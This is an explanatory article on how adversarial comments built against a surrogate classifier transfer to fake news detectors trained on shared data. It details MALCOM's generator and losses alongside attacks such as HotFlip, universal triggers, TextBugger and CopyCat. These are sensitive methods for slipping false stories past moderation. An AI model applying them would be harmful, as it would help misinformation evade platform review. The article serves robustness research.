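# How adversarial text transfers from a surrogate classifier to unseen fake news detectors trained on the same data

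## Detectors, surrogates and shared training data

A fake news detector is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, in this case "real" and "fake". Its input can be a news item's title, its body, the comments users have left under it, or some mix of these. Large platforms use similar text classifiers to moderate posts, sometimes as a first filter before human review and sometimes alone. Anyone who wants a false story to stay up, or a true one to come down, has a reason to look for text that makes the detector give the wrong label. Such text is usually called adversarial text.

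Attackers seldom have access to the detector they want to fool, called the target. They can instead train their own classifier, called a surrogate, and write text that fools it. If the text also fools the target, it has transferred. Le, Wang and Lee (2020) built such an attack in *MALCOM* using malicious comments, which are adversarial text that the attacker posts under an article without changing the article. They assumed that the surrogate and target had learned from the same training set, and they did not test different sets.

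### What a detector computes

A detector $f$ takes an article $x$ and its comments $C$ and outputs a number $f(x, C)$ between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the article is fake. The label is 1 (fake) if this number is above a threshold, typically 0.5, and 0 (real) if it is below.

Training starts from $N$ articles whose labels $y_i$ people have already settled. A training program then adjusts the detector's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make this quantity as small as possible:

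$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i\log f(x_i,C_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-f(x_i,C_i)\big)\Big]$$

For a fake article, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to it. Because the formula contains no measure of truth, training fits the parameters to whatever patterns in the text go with the labels in that particular training set. This is the basic reason the choice of training set could matter to an attacker.

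Le and colleagues attacked five detector designs. Four of them encode the article with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained model that turns a passage of text into a list of 512 numbers. The designs differ mainly in how they process the comments.

- The recurrent network goes through the comments in order and updates a running summary after each one. It joins the final summary to the article's numbers and computes a label from both.
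- The convolutional network slides small filters along each comment to pick up short patterns of words. This gives one vector per comment. The network averages them and joins the average to the article's numbers.
- TextCNN uses the same sort of filters but averages first: it represents each comment as a vector, takes the mean over all comments, and filters the mean.
- CSI, in its original form, combines the text of the comments with data on the users who took part in the discussion. Le and colleagues had no such user data, so they ran a text-only version. It is a recurrent network over the comments, and it does not read the article at all.
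- dEFEND has a co-attention layer between article and comments. The layer learns weights for how strongly parts of the article and individual comments bear on each other, and the label depends on the weighted combination.

These are small networks from 2020 or earlier, and they were not very accurate. Their F1 scores, which balance missed fakes against false alarms, ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 on one dataset and from 0.61 to 0.78 on the other, with dEFEND best on both. The text-only CSI reached an accuracy of 0.61 on the second dataset, where about 64% of the items are labeled "real". If the test items had the same mix, always answering "real" would have been slightly more accurate. This limits what we can conclude from an attack that flips CSI's output.

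### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and parameters, and can search for adversarial text by calculating how each change to the input would affect the output and making the changes that affect it most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the architecture nor the parameters.

Authors use "black-box" for two different situations. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attack that requires only the ability to query the model, which means submitting inputs and seeing the resulting labels. It calls an attack grey-box if the attacker also has partial knowledge, such as the model's confidence scores. The black-box attacker in MALCOM cannot query the target, which makes it a no-query attack. Rosenberg and colleagues also list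 access to the training set separately from access to the model, with levels ranging from no access to reading the data to adding or changing examples. By these two measures, MALCOM's attacker is unusual because it has no access to the target model but can read all of its training data.

In symbols, let $f_S$ be the surrogate and $f_T$ the target, with outputs rounded to 0 or 1. The attacker picks an article, a wanted label $L^*$, and malicious comments $C^{adv}$ such that

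$$f_S(x,\, C \oplus C^{adv}) = L^*,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new comments to the existing ones. The comments transfer if $f_T(x,\, C \oplus C^{adv}) = L^*$ as well. With $L^* = 0$ the attacker shields a fake story, and with $L^* = 1$ the attacker gets a real one flagged.

Counting transfers takes one more decision, namely which items go into the count. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, defined transfer from a model $f$ to a model $f'$ over a set of inputs $X$ as

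$$\Omega_X(f,f') = \big|\{\,x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x)\,\}\big|,$$

where $\delta_x$ is the smallest change that alters $f$'s own output on $x$. This counts every changed output of $f'$, whether or not the output was right to begin with. Le and colleagues count only articles that the target would otherwise have labelled correctly. Two percentages built on such different counts do not belong side by side without a warning.

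### What queries buy

An attacker with query access can submit a draft, look at the response and revise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, says that attackers who train a surrogate on their own data depend partly on luck for the examples to transfer. If they instead train the surrogate to copy the target's answers, they can raise the success rate with more work, because the copy gets closer to the original. Papernot and colleagues used this copying method against two commercial classification services. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a simple surrogate on the answers, and built altered inputs against it. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

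*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) provides the fullest measurements for misinformation. It introduces BODEGA, a benchmark with four tasks: detecting hyperpartisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and rumours in Twitter threads. It tests eight attack methods against four targets, from a recurrent network with about a million parameters to the seven-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma. The attacker has the training data, a general description of the target's architecture, and the target's numerical score for any input. The benchmark doesn't limit queries, but it records how many each attack used.

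These attacks can require many queries to the target classifier. In one successful case from the propaganda task, an attack tried 26 rewordings of a sentence before a one-word change reversed the decision, and that is relatively few. BERT-ATTACK, which swaps words for alternatives suggested by the language model BERT, changed the target's decision on 90% of the hyperpartisan news articles, with an average of 910 queries per article. Some other methods needed more than 2,000.

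Platforms are unlikely to let one account post 910 near-identical drafts of an article. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) therefore reran the BODEGA tasks with a cap of 50 queries per item. Platforms do not disclose how many posts they accept, so the cap is based on a rough estimate of 10 to 100 submissions a day, drawn from the help pages of post-scheduling tools. The table compares BERT-ATTACK's results with and without the cap. "Decisions changed" is the share of attacked items on which the target's label flipped. The unlimited figures average over BODEGA's four targets, while the capped ones are for a BERT target alone, so only large differences are meaningful.

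| Task | Average length in words | Decisions changed, no limit | Queries per item, no limit | Decisions changed, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 76 | 35% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 83% | 153 | 31% |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% | 860 | 5% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% | 910 | 0% |

BERT-ATTACK performs much worse on long texts because it first deletes words one at a time to find out which ones the target's score depends on. With a 700-word article, this step reaches the query limit before the method has replaced any words.

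A cap does not stop every query-based attack. The 2024 study also presents TREPAT, which makes better use of each attempt by having a language model rephrase pieces of the text. Its simpler variant changed the BERT target's decision on 30% of the hyperpartisan articles and 64% of the fact-checking items within 50 queries. However, it received a numerical score after each attempt, while a real user would normally learn only whether the post had gone through. Attacking a live system by trial and error is therefore probably harder than these experiments suggest.

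Newer and larger models were not reliably safer from attack. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the most successful attack scored 27% higher against the seven-billion-parameter Gemma than against the much smaller BERT. The score multiplies the attack's success by how closely the altered text matches the original. So the age of MALCOM's five detectors is not by itself a reason to think newer detectors are safe.

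Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion mention the connection to training data in passing. An attacker who knows what data the target was trained on can train a surrogate on the same data and query it freely, with no platform watching and no posting limit. Knowing the training data would then replace access to the target, provided that text that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

### Where the idea of transfer comes from

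Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that images distorted to fool one network often fool others. They split a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained two small networks of different sizes on one half and a third on the other. They computed tiny distortions that made the first network misread every test image, then showed the distorted images to the other two. The second network, which differed in size but shared the first's training data, misread 26.2% of them. The third, which was the same size as the first but had different training data, misread 5.9%, against roughly 2% for undistorted images. Stronger distortions raised the two networks' error rates to 98% and 43%. In this comparison, shared data helped the attack more than shared architecture did. The difference was smaller when the distortions were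 computed for the second network. Its minimal distortions fooled the first network 6.25% of the time and the third 5.1% of the time.

Three years later Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on five sets of 10,000 digits, with no images in common. More than 94% of the adversarial images transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared training data, at least for pictures of digits under fairly heavy distortion. These results don't show whether shared data makes transfer more likely, or whether the findings hold for text, where an attacker has to change whole characters or words and has no equivalent of faint noise.

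### Why separate detectors might share data

Le and colleagues argue that organisations building fake news detectors independently will end up with similar training sets. News items with reliable labels are scarce, and fact-checking organisations publish their verdicts to inform the public. Developers have an incentive to include all the published verdicts, since more labelled data makes a detector better. Le and colleagues say that in practice the training sets will differ but "can be highly overlapped", and they assume for simplicity that the sets are identical.

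The premise that labelled data is scarce holds up well. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) helps explain why labels are expensive. One of its authors, who was not a journalist, labelled a set of Twitter rumours as true, false or unverified. For rumours from the five largest news events, these labels agreed with those of professional journalists only 60 to 65% of the time. Someone building a detector therefore can't hire a few people briefly and expect labels as good as the published ones.

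The premise that fact-checkers will keep publishing verdicts for detectors to train on has weakened somewhat since 2020. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, under which outside organisations reviewed posts. In June 2025 Google said that its search results would stop displaying ClaimReview, a markup that fact-checkers use to make their verdicts machine-readable. Neither decision withdraws verdicts that are already public, so detectors can still share those as training labels. If fewer new verdicts are published, detectors that must keep up with current events will have to get their labels elsewhere, possibly each from a different source.

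The argument is weakest in its last step, from "highly overlapped" to "identical". Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, object to this step as a habit of the whole research area, and ask when an attacker would realistically know nothing about a model yet have its exact training set. They point out that companies collect and label their own data, so an attacker should expect to know less about the data than about the type of model. They grant that builders commonly use public data too. Together, the two positions suggest a training set with a public part that others can obtain and a private remainder. The size of the public part will vary from one detector to the next.

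The argument from fact-checking applies to articles and their labels but not to user comments, because fact-checkers do not publish collections of comments for detector builders to share. MALCOM's detectors learn from comments as well as articles, and its attack works entirely through comments.

Researchers, at least, routinely share datasets. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) gathers 75 public misinformation datasets under a common labelling scheme, and *Fake News Detection* (Kuntur, Wróblewska and colleagues, 2024) collects public datasets into a single portal. One of MALCOM's two datasets comes from FakeNewsNet. Thibault and colleagues report that the paper introducing FakeNewsNet had 1,190 citations on Google Scholar, which put it among the four most cited in their search. A paper that cites a dataset may not have trained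 a detector on it, though, and their survey does not count how many detectors have used each dataset. MALCOM's other dataset, PHEME, is also still in use, including in *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025) and *ISBC* (November 2026), a paper on interpreting text embeddings.

### GossipCop and PHEME

The GossipCop dataset is named after a website that checked celebrity gossip and rated stories from 0 to 10. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, treated every story rated below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's ratings fell below 5, which left too few real stories, so they added articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted all of them as real. Because these real labels depend on the publisher rather than on fact-checking, a detector could do well on this dataset by recognising E! Online's house style.

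The full collection has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real items. Le and colleagues kept only English comments of between 5 and 20 words, which left 4,792 articles (1,894 fake and 2,898 real) and 116,308 comments, or about 24 per article.

PHEME consists of Twitter conversations about nine news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash that year. Each conversation is a tweet and its replies. Journalists marked the starting tweets as rumours (claims that nobody had verified when they were posted) or non-rumours. The version that Kochkina and colleagues released has 6,425 conversations. MALCOM's version has 1,980 "fake" items, 3,486 "real" items and 52,612 comments. (MALCOM gives the total number of items as 5,476, which is ten more than the sum of the two.) PHEME has no article bodies, so Le and colleagues used the title as the body too.

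The labels "fake" and "real" fit PHEME badly. Of the 2,402 rumours in the full release, 1,067 turned out to be true, 638 were false, and 697 stayed unverified. If MALCOM's 1,980 "fake" items are PHEME's rumours, as seems likely from the counts, at least 645 of them were true, because only 1,335 rumours in the release were false or unverified. A detector trained on this dataset learns to tell rumours from other tweets, so a successful attack changes whether the detector classifies an item as a rumour.

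### Kinds and measure of overlap

"Sharing training data" can mean at least five different things, and the case for each as a description of the real world is different.

The strongest form of shared training data is an identical dataset, where the surrogate and the detector are trained on the same articles, labels and comments. MALCOM assumes this, and it happens when two research groups download the same files. Outside research, it would happen only if a company trained its detector solely on a public benchmark.

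Partly overlapping articles are more common, even when both sides believe they are using the same dataset. For example, researchers have to collect much of FakeNewsNet from the web again, and pages disappear. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection in Tweets* (2021) reports a copy of GossipCop with all 5,323 fake items but only 15,151 of the real ones. *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) reports a copy with 5,135 fake and 15,759 real.

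Two detectors can also take their labels from the same fact-checkers without sharing any training text. LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short political statements, takes its labels from the website PolitiFact. So does the political half of FakeNewsNet, which consists of whole news articles. The Twitter15 and Twitter16 rumour datasets both relied on the debunking site Snopes. Thibault and colleagues count twelve datasets of claims taken directly from fact-checking sites or other sites the datasets' makers considered reliable. Detectors that share a label source in this way inherit the same choice of topics and the same idea of what counts as false. An attacker could fairly easily learn which fact-checkers a target detector relies on if its makers name them.

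A common pool of comments is harder to obtain, because even for the same articles, the comments available depend on when each side collected them. *Credulous Users and Fake News* found that about one in seven of the tweets listed for the political half of FakeNewsNet was missing, almost certainly because it had been deleted. Those tweets spread the stories, and replies to them may well vanish at a similar rate. A platform that trains on its own comments would also have many that no outsider ever collected.

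Finally, the surrogate and the detector may start from the same pretrained language model. Four of MALCOM's five detectors read the article through the same encoder, so they shared more than their fake news data. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion note that once a design is known to perform best, it tends to appear in most solutions to related problems. A shared pretrained model is perhaps the overlap an attacker can most safely rely on, and it doesn't require the two sides to have any labelled news items in common.

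To put a number on the first two kinds, Richards and colleagues divide the examples that the two training sets share by the size of the larger set. With $D_S$ for the surrogate's training set and $D_T$ for the target's, the training-data overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|D_S \cap D_T|}{\max(|D_S|,\,|D_T|)}.$$

The overlap is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two incomplete copies of GossipCop both derive from the same list of 22,140 items, which limits how much they can differ. They share all 5,135 of the second copy's fake items and between 14,093 and 15,151 real ones. The larger copy has 20,894 items, so the overlap is between 92% and 97%. MALCOM's assumption therefore roughly holds for copies of a single public dataset.

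The formula can give a low overlap even when one set contains all of the other. If one side trains on all 22,140 items and the other on MALCOM's 4,792 of them, the overlap is about 22%, and that figure alone would not show that the target had seen everything in the surrogate's training set. The formula also does not account for a shared fact-checker or language model. For detectors that read comments, it does not specify whether the same article with different comments counts as a shared example.

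Nobody outside the companies can calculate any of this for detectors in actual use, because their training data is mostly undisclosed. Richards and colleagues note that many companies describe the types of model they build but rarely release the labelled data. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion add that platforms usually keep the filter itself secret and probably update it often to keep up with current topics. An attacker who guessed the training set correctly one month might therefore have an outdated version the next.

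## How adversarial text is built against the surrogate

In MALCOM, Le and colleagues used a recurrent surrogate of the kind described earlier to train a generator, a second network that writes a new comment for any article it is given. They trained the surrogate, the generator and all five targets on the same labelled nine tenths of each dataset, then attacked articles from the remaining tenth, which none of the models had seen.

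### Training the surrogate and the generator

The surrogate learns by minimising the loss given earlier for detectors in general. With $\ell(y,p) = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ as shorthand for one article's share of it, the surrogate's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i,\; f_S(x_i, C_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_S$ stands for the surrogate's parameters and, as before, the $N$ training articles $x_i$ have real comments $C_i$ and labels $y_i$.

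The generator $G$ writes one word at a time. It takes the article $x$ and a list of random numbers $z$, so that one article can yield many different comments. The probability that it writes a comment $c$ with the words $c_1,\dots,c_T$ is

$$p(c \mid x, z;\, \theta_G) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},\, x,\, z;\, \theta_G),$$

where $\theta_G$ stands for the generator's parameters. Le and colleagues first train $G$ to imitate real commenters, by making the real comments under each training article as probable as possible. During this stage $G$ predicts each next word from the real comment's earlier words, even where its own guesses would have been different. This is called teacher forcing, and it stops one bad guess from spoiling the rest of the sentence. The labels play no part yet. The pretrained generator can write something that looks like a comment, but nothing has pushed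 it towards comments that change a verdict.

### Style and relevance

Next comes a loop with three kinds of update. The first concerns style and uses a generative adversarial network, a set-up in which two networks train against each other. A discriminator $D$ scores comments, and $G$ tries to write comments that $D$ cannot tell from real ones. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(G(x,z)) - D(c)\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(c) - D(G(x,z))\big)\big].$$

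Here, $c$ is a real comment, $G(x,z)$ is a generated one, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With the signs as Le and colleagues print them, a high score from $D$ means that a comment looks machine-written. Training $D$ raises the scores of generated comments above those of real ones, and training $G$ lowers the scores of generated comments. Both networks use the design from *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019).

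The second update makes comments fit the news. It minimises a distance between headlines and generated comments called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h,h') + \mathbb{E}\,k(c^*,c^{*\prime}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h,c^*)\,\Big]^{1/2}$$

$h$ and $h'$ are headlines, $c^*$ and $c^{*\prime}$ are generated comments, and $k$ measures similarity, from close to 0 for very different texts to close to 1 for near-identical ones. Minimizing this expression makes the generated comments more similar to the headlines. It also lowers the middle term, the similarity of generated comments to each other, which should make $G$ less likely to repeat the same comment. Le and colleagues use headlines because they are shorter than articles and earlier research found that social media users rely on them more than on the article text when commenting and sharing.

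### The attack loss

The third update uses the surrogate. Let $c_i^*$ be the comment that $G$ writes for article $i$, and $L^*$ the label the attacker wants. The attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta_G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(L^*,\; f_S(x_i,\, C_i \oplus \{c_i^*\})\big).$$

This is the surrogate's loss with the attacker's target label in place of the true one and the generated comment added to the real comments. Training now updates the generator's parameters instead of the surrogate's. For an attacker who wants fake stories to pass as real, $L^*=0$ and each article contributes $-\log(1-f_S)$, which shrinks as the surrogate's probability of "fake" falls.

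The whole objective is

$$\min_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_S;\qquad \min_{\theta_D}\mathcal{L}_D;\qquad \min_{\theta_G}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big),$$

where $\theta_D$ are the discriminator's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the pretraining loss, the negative log-probability of the real comments. The generator's four terms carry equal weight. As a procedure, it runs like this:

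1. Pretrain the generator on real comments.
2. Train the surrogate on the labelled articles and their comments.
3. On small batches of training articles, update the generator and discriminator for style, then the generator for relevance, then the generator for the attack.
4. Repeat step 3 until the training settles.

The formula differs slightly from the procedure in that it keeps the imitation term throughout, while the procedure lists it only as pretraining. The procedure also keeps the surrogate fixed once the loop begins, so the generator always trains against the same classifier.

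To attack a new article, the attacker has $G$ write several comments from different random numbers and keeps the one whose topics best match the article's. This choice doesn't use the surrogate, so any ability the comment has to fool a detector must come from $G$ itself.

### Getting gradients through words

The style, relevance and attack updates all need a gradient to improve $G$, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training program computes it backwards, from the surrogate's output through the surrogate to the comment, and from the comment into the generator. The calculation fails where $G$ picks a word, because the loss doesn't change smoothly there and so has no usable slope. If a small adjustment raises a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, $G$ usually picks the same word as before, and the loss doesn't change. Occasionally it picks a different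 word, and the loss jumps.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, describe a way round this. One can pick word $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ by adding a random number $g_i$ to each $\log\pi_i$ and taking the word with the largest sum, provided that the $g_i$ come from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. This puts all the randomness into the $g_i$, which don't depend on the generator's parameters. What remains is the hard choice of the largest sum, and Jang and colleagues replace it with a soft one:

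$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log\pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

This yields a set of weights $w_i$ instead of a single word. The weights add up to 1 and change smoothly with the probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close they come to a single choice. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the second word has the largest sum. The weights are about 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09 at $\tau=1$, and lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 gives the second word 99.7% of the weight.

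A classifier can take such a mixture of words as input because it turns words into lists of numbers, which can be averaged. The gradient can then pass from the surrogate's output back to the generator. At low temperatures the mixtures are close to real words, but the gradients are erratic. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients until, at high temperatures, the mixtures no longer resemble any real word. The comments an attacker posts must consist of whole words, so the training signal is always an approximation. Earlier text generators of this kind struggled with that approximation, and according to Nie and colleagues, RelGAN was the first generative adversarial network to produce realistic text with this method.

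An alternative method needs only the classifier's score for each finished comment and no gradient through the classifier, but it is much noisier. When Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, the score-only method ended with a test loss of 73.1, compared with 59.0 for the Gumbel-softmax (lower is better). The Gumbel-softmax method requires a classifier whose inner workings the attacker can access, which is why a no-query attack like MALCOM needs a surrogate.

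### What the style and attack parts contribute

Le and colleagues removed the style part (which includes relevance), the attack part, or both, and tested the resulting generators on the surrogate. Each attacked article had no other comments, and the target label was "real". They measured success as the share of articles the surrogate labelled "real", out of those it would otherwise have labelled correctly. They measured quality by how many word sequences the comments shared with human comments from the test set, and relevance by comparing the topics of the comment and the article.

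| Generator | GossipCop: quality | relevance | success | PHEME: quality | relevance | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.645 | 0.727 | 39.2% | 0.759 | 0.845 | 51.9% |
| Style only | 0.741 | 0.769 | 43.4% | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Attack only | 0.740 | 0.659 | 98.6% | 0.517 | 0.732 | 100% |
| Both | 0.759 | 0.730 | 98.1% | 0.776 | 0.812 | 96.6% |

The "style only" row for PHEME is unusable as printed because it lists a relevance of 1.431, and the maximum is 1. The numbers seem to be one column too far to the right, which would mean the success rate is missing.

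The attack part accounts for an estimated 45 to 60 percentage points of the 98% success rate. A generator that only imitates commenters already gets the wanted label on 39% of the GossipCop articles and 52% of the PHEME ones. With no other comments to go on, the surrogate is easy to sway, or perhaps just often wrong.

The style part mostly restores the writing quality lost to the attack part. Without it, the generator's attacks succeeded more often, but its writing got worse and it ended up repeating a few words. On PHEME, the attack part alone cut quality from 0.759 to 0.517. Adding the style part raised it to 0.776 and lowered attack success by about three points. The style part matters to an attacker mainly because a platform may filter out odd or irrelevant comments.

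Neither text measure is very reliable. On GossipCop, human comments that Le and colleagues took from the training set scored 0.650 for quality, below MALCOM's 0.759, because people use a more varied vocabulary. The printed formula for relevance is one minus a similarity, so it would give the least related comments the highest scores. This is probably a misprint, since adding topic words to a comment raised its score.

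### Four simpler attacks

Le and colleagues compared MALCOM with four other methods. Their example is an article about the actress Renée Zellweger.

CopyCat, devised as a simple baseline, reuses a random comment from a related article in the training set that has the target label. For the Zellweger article, it picked "her dad gave her a great smile". It uses nothing from the surrogate, neither gradients nor scores. The idea is that a comment on a real story may carry some of the signs a detector uses to recognise real stories.

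The other three methods start from CopyCat's comment and change it with the surrogate's help. The first comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, and swaps the most influential word or character. Trying every swap in a 20-word comment with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take about 200,000 runs of the classifier. HotFlip estimates them all from a single run and one gradient calculation. If $J$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, then replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at some position changes it by roughly

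$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a},$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the switches that say which word stands at that position. HotFlip makes the swap with the largest estimated increase. In the example, "gave" became "got".

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on classifiers that take individual characters as input. When they attacked a word-based classifier of film reviews under strict rules to preserve meaning, one or two word swaps fooled it on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. MALCOM's version of HotFlip succeeded 80% of the time on GossipCop and 96% on PHEME, but its task was easier because CopyCat's comments had already succeeded at least half the time before they were edited, and the edited comment was the only one under the article.

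Universal triggers are short phrases that work on many inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the phrase $t$ that minimises the average penalty for the wanted label over a whole set of texts $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\ell\big(L^*,\, f_S(t \oplus x)\big)\big]$$

The attack starts with a meaningless phrase, such as one common word repeated, and puts it in front of each text in a batch. It then averages the gradients over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to choose better words, one position at a time, before repeating the process with new batches. A three-word phrase found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer phrases worked better, with one word lowering accuracy to 46% and ten words lowering it to 13%.

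Le and colleagues adapted the method to comments by searching for one phrase per topic and allowing only the 30 words most typical of that topic, so that the phrase would not look out of place. Even so, the Zellweger comment ended up with three disconnected words in front of it. Later work has tried to make triggers read naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports effective phrases that also look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same goal for sentiment classifiers.

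*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) makes small changes that a human reader will skim over. It first ranks words by their influence on the classifier, using gradients if it has access to the model and otherwise deleting each word in turn to see how far the score drops. It then tries five edits on the top-ranked words: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a look-alike or neighbouring one, or replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps whichever edit most lowers the score for the correct label. Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a misspelled word loses its meaning for the classifier. In the example, TextBugger put a space into "gave".

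Which words an attack changes matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues changed a random 10% of the words in film reviews, they fooled their three classifiers at most 2.7% of the time. TextBugger fooled the same classifiers 80 to 95% of the time, usually while changing fewer words.

| Method | What it takes from the surrogate | What it takes from the training data | Success on the surrogate, GossipCop | PHEME |
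|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | nothing | a real comment with the wanted label | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| HotFlip | gradient for one comment | CopyCat's comment | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| Universal triggers | gradients averaged over many comments | CopyCat's comment and typical topic words | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| TextBugger | gradients or scores for one comment | CopyCat's comment | 74.9% | 97.5% |
| MALCOM | gradients averaged over many articles | comments and headlines to imitate | 98.1% | 96.6% |

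On PHEME, CopyCat reached 78% using data alone, without the surrogate. That is most of what the other four methods achieved, and those four are within three points of each other. They differ more on GossipCop, where the two methods that learn from many examples did clearly better than the two that edit a single comment.

### Attacks without a surrogate

Researchers have since extended CopyCat's approach. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* describes an attack on dEFEND that groups the articles and comments of FakeNewsNet by topic and measures the distances between them. The attack finds real user comments that sway the detector on a given topic, and some generic ones that work more widely, similar to universal triggers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Koren, Underwood and colleagues also attack detectors with real user comments.

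Language models can also write adversarial text without a surrogate. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had three open models write misleading comments for Chinese and English social media posts. Each model received the news item, one of its original comments and a general type of manipulation, such as distorting facts or stirring up emotion. The models wrote without gradients or scores from any detector. The comments still lowered dEFEND's F1 score from 0.90 to 0.73 on one Chinese dataset and from 0.88 to 0.56 on another.

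This attack needs no knowledge of the target's training data, but it is less reliable than MALCOM was on its surrogate. Against Tong and colleagues' own detector, before they trained it to resist such comments, it succeeded 21 to 28% of the time on average, depending on the type of manipulation. They define success as turning a correct decision into a wrong one, but their rate is 14.5% even without malicious comments, so part of it must be ordinary error. The detector and conditions also differed from MALCOM's, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing surrogate alone.

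### Where shared data enters the attack

The assumption that attacker and target share a training set is usually thought to matter because a surrogate trained on the target's data should resemble the target. MALCOM also uses the shared data in several other ways.

The generator learns to write from the comments in the training set, and the discriminator's examples of real comments come from the same set. The malicious comments therefore use words and phrases that also appeared in the targets' labeled training data. A generator trained on comments from another site might use words that the targets never learned to respond to. The attack loss also depends on the shared data, because it measures success on articles that the surrogate and the targets have already been fitted to.

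CopyCat depends more directly on shared data, because the target has probably trained on the exact comment the attacker posts, with the label the attacker wants. But Le and colleagues report their detectors' accuracy using the first ten comments per article. If the detectors also trained on only those ten, a comment picked at random from a GossipCop article with the average 24 comments would have a 42% chance of being among them. The chance is probably higher for PHEME, which averages fewer than ten comments per item.

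CopyCat also finds related articles with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same pretrained model that four of the five targets use to encode the article. It therefore picks comments from articles that those four targets also encode similarly. An attacker would lose this advantage against a detector with a different encoder.

HotFlip, universal triggers and TextBugger inherit all of this from the comment they start with. When Le and colleagues started these attacks from the article's title, the average success rate was 75%. It was 78% from an existing comment under the article and 89% from CopyCat's comment. They say these averages cover both white-box and black-box attacks, but 89% is exactly the average of the three methods' white-box scores, and their black-box scores are lower. The benefit of CopyCat's comments may therefore have been measured only on the surrogate.

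Le and colleagues did not isolate the effect of any of these routes. If they had trained the surrogate on one half of the data and the generator on the other, they could have told whether the surrogate's resemblance to the target matters more than the comments' resemblance to the target's training text.

### Does learning from many articles help?

MALCOM and universal triggers did well against the surrogate on both datasets. Le and colleagues attribute this to both methods learning from a set of examples, whereas TextBugger exploits one known weakness without learning. *White-to-Black* (2019) similarly criticizes HotFlip because it "does not gain any knowledge from optimizing over multiple examples".

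This explanation may also apply to transfer. A method that edits one comment searches for any change that moves the surrogate's output on that one input, and the change may exploit a quirk of the surrogate's parameters that no other model shares. A generator has to lower an average over thousands of articles, so a quirk that helps with only one article has little effect. Patterns that work on many articles are more likely to come from the training data, and a target trained on the same data has probably learned them too.

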